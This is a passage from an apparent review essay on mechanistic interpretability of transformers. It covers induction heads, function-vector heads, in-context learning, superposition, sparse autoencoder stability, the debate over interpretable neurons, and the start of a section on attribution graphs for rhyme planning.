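| 2 | Voss | "after Mira" |
| 3 | phoned | "after Voss" |
| 4 | and | "after phoned" |
| 5 | Mira | "after and" |

At position 5, the induction head turns "Mira" into a query that matches the note "after Mira" at position 2. The head then attends to position 2, copies "Voss" and raises its score as the next token. The same steps work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

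A single head can't do this because it computes its attention from the vectors at two positions, and without the note, the vector at "Voss" holds no information about the word before it. Ordinary single-layer transformers therefore have no induction heads.

### Taking small transformers apart

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. These models are simple enough to rewrite as a sum of paths from input to output, which researchers can inspect one at a time. A model with no layers learned only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A one-layer model also learned rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer could also use the output of heads in the first.

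In the two-layer model the team examined most closely, the only substantial connections between heads came from a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. A software bug introduced an error into their diagram of these connections, so the tests that followed matter more. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the second-layer heads connected to this first-layer head often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next. Because these heads might have learned common phrases, the team also tested them on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the earlier copies of the upcoming tokens.

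Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If a head matches and copies tokens, the relevant matrices should tend to send each token's vector back towards itself, which shows up as positive eigenvalues. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The check could have failed, because the researchers had picked out these heads by the strength of their connections, which doesn't by itself make eigenvalues positive.

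### An abrupt change during training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training, from single-layer ones to one with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

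Induction heads formed in the same short period, which was also visible as a bump in the overall loss. Neither change happened in the one-layer models. The models' new mistakes also fitted the explanation. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" during this period.

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

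$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should now be enough. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Ablations gave the best evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. But the team had no ablations for the large models, where they would have been expensive. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence like this:

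| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random tokens and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another, given lines that each followed one of four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right template. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but a few selected heads can't establish that. Olsson and colleagues also noted that other kinds of cooperating heads might form at the same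 time as induction heads and be responsible for much of in-context learning.

### How the narrow claim held up

The narrow claim is that induction heads exist and copy repeated patterns. Other teams have found them in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also found them, using a method that wasn't designed to look for them. It ranks heads by how far their attention departs from its average behaviour, and three induction heads came in the top twenty. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how the heads form in a simplified transformer, where the time until they appear grows with the square of the context length.

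Most of these studies identify induction heads by where they attend on repeated random tokens, so they replicate the effect more directly than the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, based on positions. In the example above, an earlier head would attend from the second "Mira" to the first and copy its position, 1, and the induction head would then add one and attend to position 2. Barez and colleagues also describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex, though built on the same principle.

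### Function-vector heads

The broad claim did less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. To find these, researchers take a task such as giving antonyms and average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate it. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace one head's output with its average:

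$$\text{score} = p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{output replaced}) - p(\text{correct answer})$$

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15. Adding up the averages from the best heads gives a function vector, which can make a model produce antonyms without any examples. (The symbolic induction heads described earlier turned out to be essentially these heads.)

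Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Researchers who ablate many induction heads therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors. This affects how to interpret earlier evidence such as the ablations by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, which *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites in support of the broad claim.

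Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The selection method favors function-vector heads in this comparison because they are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, whereas induction heads are selected for copying random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. The result is still strong evidence against the broad claim as it applies to few-shot learning.

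On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the order reversed, and induction heads mattered more in most models. They had explained that they were studying falling loss, not few-shot learning, but later researchers often treated their result as explaining both.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class and found the same reversal. They also plotted the change in loss token by token. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in a text. But it raised the loss nearly as much early in the text, so the increase mostly cancels out in the 2022 measure, which is the difference between early and late loss. That measure therefore understates what function-vector heads contribute.

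The balance also depends on architecture. Kapl and colleagues' other two models reused layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same block twice. These models relied more on induction heads for both kinds of in-context learning, although function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks.

"Function-vector head" may be too broad a category. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) examined candidate heads in three Pythia models and found that some supported the correct answer while others suppressed it. Ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, ablating either group had a clear effect but ablating both had almost none, so a researcher who only ablated them together might have concluded that neither mattered. Some heads that suppressed correct answers in one task supported them in another.

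### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

In Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and that these scores then fell. They saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that copying is an early, simple solution from which models develop the more abstract one. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs throughout, with induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. They think this explanation fits the evidence less well, because function-vector heads with low induction scores matter too.

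They proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained one billion-parameter model in the usual way and a second with no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by copying, which made up 31.7% of the total. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, and only one of its 128 heads ever had a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens hardly affected copying.

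The abrupt change disappeared, but few-shot learning remained. On 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as the one about capitals, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the other model 19.5%. The ordinary model had sometimes copied an answer that was in the examples. When the researchers prevented this, its average fell to 15.1%, while the other model averaged 22.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered in the other model.

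Models can therefore learn from examples without the sudden appearance of many induction heads. Some copying survived, so a small amount might still be necessary. Accuracy was low in both models, and larger models could behave differently.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. According to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a transformer can do something equivalent with the examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. This account is theory-first because it starts with a known learning algorithm and the question of whether attention could carry it out.

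Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$ with a linear rule $y = Wx$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples with step size $\eta$ gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier answers, where each weight is the dot product of the new input and an earlier one. An attention head computes the same thing if its softmax, the step that makes its weights add up to one, is removed. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which fits the rule "double the number".

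An induction head has nothing to copy here, since 6 doesn't occur in the prompt. Unlike the circuit account, the gradient-descent account covers how a model could work out a new answer from examples and how that answer should change as the model sees more of them. The 2022 paper also reports that attention-only transformers arrive at this solution when trained on simple regression tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this says little about language models, which learn from ordinary text and not from long series of regression problems. The theoretical construction also needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's are far less sparse. The order of the examples affects a language model's answers but makes no difference to basic gradient descent, which averages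 the error over all of them. In comparisons on LLaMA-7B, learning from the prompt and training on the same examples changed the model's outputs in different ways.

The argument about order rules out an exact equivalence but not a looser resemblance. Even for regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error. There is good evidence that transformers can learn some optimisation algorithm when it helps with the task, but much less evidence that language models use one for few-shot learning.

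### Induction heads and human episodic memory

The other theory-led account comes from psychology. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a word from nearby in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, an influential model of this behaviour.

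CMR includes a context $t$ that drifts as each word arrives:

$$t_i = \rho\,t_{i-1} + \beta\,t_i^{\text{in}}$$

The last term is the new word's contribution, and $\rho$ keeps the length of the vector at 1. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and the words' vectors don't overlap, the latest word has a weight of 0.7, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then cues nearby words. If $\beta$ is 1, the context holds only the latest word and recall follows the original order exactly.

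Li and colleagues showed that these two steps, from word to context and from context to the next word, correspond to the position-based induction circuit, with context in place of position. They then fitted CMR to the attention of heads in 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

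An ideal induction head attends to exactly one token, but real ones also respond to its neighbours, more to those after it than to those before. The circuit account leaves this out. Li and colleagues suggest that responding to neighbouring tokens might be useful because they can still help the model to continue if it has encoded the next token badly.

The evidence that this resemblance matters for in-context learning is weaker. Ablating the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR worsened most models' in-context learning scores more than ablating random heads did. But Li and colleagues based these scores on the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and many of the ablated heads were induction heads anyway. They acknowledge that the experiment can't show that the human-like spread of attention caused the effect. CMR also fitted a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token,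 so a head that fits CMR well isn't necessarily an induction head.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested the outputs of eight models with a task based on free recall. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated the middle word, and recorded the probability of each word coming next. People's recall falls off gradually on either side of the repeated word. For most of the models, the probability instead peaked at the word immediately after it and was nearly flat elsewhere. The Llama models had almost no peak, and one version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word.

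Ablating 100 induction heads greatly reduced the peak where there was one, while ablating random heads usually raised it. This supports the circuit account and counts against a close match with free recall. The two studies may be compatible, because Li and colleagues fitted the raw attention scores, before softmax. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so a gradual slope can become a single peak in what the head copies.

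The comparison with memory has also prompted experiments that the circuit account wouldn't have suggested. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) examines how models judge which of two things came first in a text. It reports that a single attention head brings back information about when something occurred and has a causal role in these judgements.

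## Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Curve detectors were among the easier neurons to understand in InceptionV1. Deeper in the network, OpenAI's team kept finding polysemantic neurons, and its explanation for them grew into superposition, a general theory of how neural networks store information. Data-first work had thus produced a theory, and because of it many researchers stopped studying neurons and trained sparse autoencoders to find features instead. In October 2026, a member of the original team argued that the theory was based on a misreading.

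### The car circuit

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a later neuron has a positive weight on this one, a researcher can't tell from the weight whether the connection concerns cats or cars.

*Zoom In* described a circuit that seemed to explain why such neurons exist. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron for cars, which combines earlier features such as wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car signal went to several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suggested that this saves space. A dog and a car rarely appear in the same spot, so the network could record a car as an unusual pattern across the dog neurons, and later neurons could recover the car from that pattern.

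### More features than dimensions

Suppose, for example, that a layer has only two dimensions and has to store three features, each either present or absent. The features can have directions 120 degrees apart: car (1, 0), dog (−0.5, 0.87) and boat (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores the sum of the directions for the features present in the picture. To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

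| In the picture | Stored vector | Reading for car, dog, boat |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a single active feature perfectly and two active features at half strength, but when all three are active they cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 5% of pictures, two or more appear together in 0.7% of pictures, so the layer almost always recovers the features correctly. That share rises to half when each feature appears in 50% of pictures. Both of the layer's dimensions respond to more than one feature, so a researcher who examined them separately would call them polysemantic.

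In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic (2022) trained small networks to solve this kind of problem with artificial features $x$:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the features' directions, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $b$ is zero in the example above. When features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. They stored more features than they had dimensions when features were rare, using directions that were not orthogonal.

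So superposition can be the best solution to a storage problem, but it may not be what makes neurons polysemantic in real networks. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemantic neurons could arise. The simplest is that features lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If car is (1, 1) and dog is (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, although there are only two features and they don't interfere. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a result of this kind for the image network AlexNet, where principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) explained the network more completely and more understandably than neurons did. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so this result counts against neurons as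 the unit of study without supporting superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder's two goals

If a network does store features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a much longer list of feature activations $z$, from which it rebuilds the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

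Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that prevents negative activations, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A typical SAE for the smallest GPT-2 model rewrites 768 numbers using a dictionary of 16,384 features, nearly all of them inactive on any given token. In the original version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i$$

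The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the total feature activation, and $\alpha$ sets its weight relative to the error. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild $h$ exactly from the first two features, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

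The penalty also shrinks correct activations. In the example, the loss is lowest when the third feature's activation is 4.95 instead of 5. Many newer SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations, a design called TopK.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for image features that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few features per patch. Their loss had the same two parts as an SAE's. The resulting features looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Olshausen and Field solved a separate optimisation problem for each patch, whereas an SAE learns an encoder that produces the feature activations in one step.

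They could also compare their features with an independent result, because physiologists had already recorded from simple cells. Users of SAEs can't make this comparison, because nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model. An SAE's loss rewards sparseness, so it will return sparse features whether or not the model uses them.

Even so, the early results were encouraging. SAE features were usually much easier to describe than neurons, and researchers soon trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that SAEs also split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

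### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs discover features that are really there, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs trained on the same data in the same order that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

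By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses patterns that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

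Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature came back. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared different kinds of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
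|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These SAEs look more stable than those of Paulo and Belrose, perhaps because their dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only decoder vectors. SAEs trained with the original penalty have the most repeatable features but reconstruct activations less accurately. About 8% of the TopK SAEs' features were still unstable after longer training, on up to 10 billion tokens.

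Removing a set of unstable features damaged the model much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, even though the two sets were active about equally often in total. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that much of the instability comes from an arbitrary choice of axes. Two surveyors can map the same field with differently angled grids, and none of their grid lines will match. They tested this idea on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across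 seeds.

In GPT-2 too, the unstable features of one SAE spanned a space very similar to that of another's, which is good evidence that the features aren't just noise. But the space had roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the full set of activations, and even random spaces that large overlap a great deal. It is also hard to see how anyone could describe such a large space in words, so it is a poor substitute for a feature that means "Supreme Court citation".

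Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an SAE can function well even if its features are not reproducible.

### Random networks and practical tasks

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automated methods still found plausible descriptions for the features. This is possibly because text already has sparse structure, such as words that appear only in legal documents, and a random network largely preserves it. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random GPT-2, descriptions could again score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, and stability is better evidence.

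SAEs have also disappointed in practical use. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs were worse than ordinary probes, trained directly on the activations, at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The team had also tried and failed to use SAEs for other tasks, including making a model unlearn information, and made SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAEs sometimes beat other probing methods on single datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent gain.

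A probe trained on labelled examples is hard for an SAE to beat, because it is trained on the exact question researchers want to answer. SAEs may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. Google DeepMind has since released new SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as valuable and extends them to whole turns of a conversation. But the ambition to list everything in a model has faded. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from fully decomposing models and towards monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour.

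### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew their interpretation of it in October 2026. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from its pattern across the dog neurons. According to the essay, no later neuron does this, and the connections reflect ordinary generalisation. Cammarata also writes that the team never saw another such circuit, and knows of no other published example.

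The essay attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. When the team first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it on the same data with design improvements developed since, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The number of neurons hadn't changed, so this counts against the idea that the original network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

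Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might well call it polysemantic.

This example also shows how hard the idea could be to disprove. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so the theory needs a limit on what counts as related. The essay, which describes itself as informal and a working hypothesis, treats what counts as "one thing" as fairly unimportant, but the disagreement depends on it.

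The same difficulty affects its figures for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and a pole is one of those two signs. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative therefore counts as two clean poles. The figures also depend on how weak an activation the audit includes. For strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are non-arbitrary.

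Earlier studies had very different results. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That same year, Anthropic gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so comparing the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

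### Neurons in Qwen and Llama

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata also co-authored. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

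They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the neuron's activity into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested them. With these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling text that activated a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description that mentioned "Colorado" but missed the tornadoes would still pass. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

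Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions with a different measure in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and they used the J-lens to read that vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

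Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

Much of the apparent disagreement with earlier work therefore comes from asking a different question. The 2020 team asked what activates a neuron, and by that standard the John neuron would still count as polysemantic. The J-lens also favours directions with consistent effects on the model's words, so it may miss a second meaning that doesn't correspond to a word.

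In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. So neurons share the SAE's weakness against trained classifiers, but researchers don't need to train a second network to find them.

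### Replies to the return to neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, objects that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

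Goodfire had left an expert that processes every token out of its ablation. inneratom-ai counted that expert and found that Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a routed expert processes only the tokens sent to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as routing did. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used.

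These results weaken the claim that a few neurons account for nearly all the computation, but they don't show that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A larger model may simply use more concepts per token. Goodfire's sparsity result doesn't rule out superposition either, since the theory predicts that networks pack features together when the features are rarely active.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a different objection. One of the original purposes of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently in those. Goodfire's focus on strong activations makes this a reasonable worry, but one could say the same of SAE features, which also come from a particular dataset.

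In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons each add their own vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the rest have to overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

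### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Researchers no longer seem to seriously dispute that some neurons respond to several things, that many neurons in recent models have a short and useful description, and that the features an SAE finds depend partly on its random seed. If the residual stream represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions for those concepts must overlap. The open question is whether neurons that mix concepts do so arbitrarily.

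Training the same network with many random seeds would help to show why neurons combine the concepts they do. If concepts share a neuron only because they rarely appear together, the combinations should vary from seed to seed. One network might combine cars with dogs and another cars with mushrooms. If neurons instead start with one concept and extend to related ones, the same combinations should recur, and snapshots saved during training should show the steps between them. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could judge how related the concepts are in real combinations and in shuffled ones. The shuffled combinations should be chosen so that their concepts appear together in the data about as rarely as those in the real ones, because superposition also predicts that concepts sharing a neuron will seldom appear together.

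Researchers should repeat the experiment with networks of different sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in small networks will combine more unrelated features, whereas Cammarata expects them to represent broader concepts. To test the disputed step in the car circuit, researchers could ablate only the car pattern in a group of dog neurons, then check whether later neurons still respond to cars. If they do, they weren't relying on the pattern.

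The best unit of analysis may differ between layers and concepts. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or subspace, as a hypothesis to test. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read information about a task after excluding all the neurons that individually responded to it. The same check on a language model would show whether a concept that seems to be represented by one neuron is also represented across many others.

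### One circuit and a persuasive theory

If Cammarata is right about the car circuit, researchers generalized from a single example that they had misread. But the field's agreement also rested on other work. The toy model provided a mechanism, the low scores of 2023 suggested that neurons were unusable as units of analysis, and researchers using sparse probes reported finding superposition in real language models that same year.

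These results agreed, which made the weakness in each easier to overlook. The toy model shows only what networks can do under chosen conditions, and a low score can result from a poor description as easily as from a messy neuron. Earlier circuit studies had also put neurons at a disadvantage against SAE features by representing them with the MLP's output vector instead of its hidden units, which come before that output. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce used the hidden units and found neuron circuits as sparse and faithful as those built from SAE features.

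Because of superposition, researchers expected that studying neurons would fail, so few had reason to check whether it did. The case for clean neurons now needs scrutiny too. Its most detailed evidence comes from one company's study of one model, and its main figure, 90%, comes from a preliminary audit of another model. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure.

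## Planning ahead in rhyming poetry

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features in a language model affect one another and lead to the next word, which a list of active features doesn't explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, they made a data-first discovery that features for possible rhyming words were active before the line had begun.

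### From transcoder to attribution graph

A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the kind that Anthropic used, a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

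$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against sparseness. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

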